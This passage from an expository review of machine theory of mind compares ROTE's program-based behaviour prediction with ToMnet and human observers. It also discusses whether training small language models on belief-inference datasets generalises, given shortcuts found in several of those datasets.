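ROTE, the system from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describes behaviour as short Python programs. Writing the programs takes longer than one direct prompt or one pass through a trained network, but the observer can then run the same programs for every further prediction. AutoToM and direct prompting have to generate new text each time, so ROTE can be orders of magnitude faster for long predictions.

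Jha and colleagues tested ROTE mainly in a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where scripted agents followed ten routines, seven of which were types of patrol. The learned baseline, an LSTM network modelled on ToMnet, trained on about 900 recordings of these agents and then predicted their actions in new recordings. ROTE had no such training but was still significantly more accurate, both for the next action and for the next ten. This is impressive because the network had trained on the same agents it was tested on. However, the recordings contained only 50,000 steps in total, while ToMnet used 32 million examples.

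In another test, the observers watched an agent for 20 steps and then predicted its next 10 actions in a different grid. ROTE reused its programs without changing their weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than the other methods. One would expect programs to do well on this test, because a rule like "follow the wall anticlockwise" applies in any grid.

The researchers also asked ten people to act out the routines, and 25 others to predict what those people would do next. ROTE matched the human predictors overall. It beat them on repetitive movements, such as walking in an L-shape, but they were much better at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The language model that wrote the programs was small, with 16 billion parameters, and a stronger one might close the gap.

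A program can express goals that are not on a fixed list. One of the scripted agents patrolled the corners of the grid while steering around coloured blocks, which it treated as harmful. A program can express this avoidance in one line, whereas ToMnet has no output for it. ROTE predicts actions rather than goals, so a reader has to look for the goal in the program's code, which may not contain one. A program that reproduces the agent's route without specifying the destination may predict its actions just as well for a while.

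ROTE also models mistakes more crudely than the Boltzmann formula does. It divides a small probability ε equally among all the actions that a program doesn't predict, so minor mistakes are as likely as disastrous ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning often chooses at random between two good actions but almost never takes a bad one, and no single value of ε describes both behaviours.

ROTE also outperformed the other methods at predicting agents that nobody had scripted. These were robot assistants controlled by a language model in a household simulator with 19 high-level actions, and ROTE had to predict their next action. Its accuracy in this simulator fell sharply when Jha and colleagues made it write programs as strict sets of states and transitions. The assistants are neural networks, but they are probably much easier for another language model to predict than an agent that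 learned to move by trial and error, because their behaviour comes from a model trained on human text and follows instructions in English.

### Training on theory-of-mind tasks

Further training might make a language model a better observer. Sets of questions about people's beliefs and intentions suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. But the model might learn patterns specific to those questions instead of learning to infer beliefs and intentions in general.

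Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each of the seven possible combinations of three such data sets, then tested it on a fourth, OpenToM. Accuracy on the training tasks rose steeply, in one case from 27 to over 90 per cent. On OpenToM, however, the trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the original model when asked to reason step by step. The gains also failed to carry over to a different question format, as models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a conversation were hardly better at listing which of its participants knew something.

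Some of the questions were about nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Ben believes. The untrained model scored highest on questions with one level of belief, at 66 per cent, and got 34 per cent on those with four. After training on one to three levels, its accuracy rose with each level, from 73 per cent for one to 94 per cent for four, even though it had not been trained on four. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had learned a pattern in the way a template generated the stories.

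*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that in nearly every story, the answer is where the object was when the outermost person in the chain left the scene, whatever the others believe. This rule alone gets 99 per cent of the questions with three or four levels right. The paper's audit of eight data sets found shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training, but none in OpenToM, which they had used for testing.

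The 2026 study then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on clean data. It compared reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward for a correct answer, with supervised training on the answers alone. The table shows percentage accuracy on material that differed from the training data.

| Training data | Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
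|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, one level of belief | OpenToM, two levels | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM (stories) | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| Flats in MMToM | Five other settings | 47.8 | 69.0 | 80.9 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did best in every comparison. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers changed a story slightly to reverse the right answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". Its accuracy on OpenToM fell by 8 points, while the supervised model's fell by 17.

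The evidence for transfer between data sets is weaker than the table suggests. ExploreToM is one of the four data sets with shortcuts, so a gain there is hard to interpret. The gain on ToMATO is 2.9 points. Sarangi and Salam's best model gained almost as much on OpenToM, 2.6 points, and they did not count that as a significant improvement. The results for deeper beliefs and new settings are much stronger, but those tests are close to the training data. The 2026 study does show that poor training data explains much of the earlier failure, but it is less clear how far the learned skill extends.

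For small models, training also compares well with elaborate prompting. On OpenToM, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 57 per cent using AutoToM, while the trained model scored 89 per cent with a single answer per question.

In all of this work, the model has to infer the mental states of story characters, speakers in invented conversations or simulated residents of a flat. Nobody seems to have trained a language model in the same way on records of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents that Brown and Young tested could provide questions with checkable answers, but a language model trained on those questions would again depend on a purpose-built population of agents.
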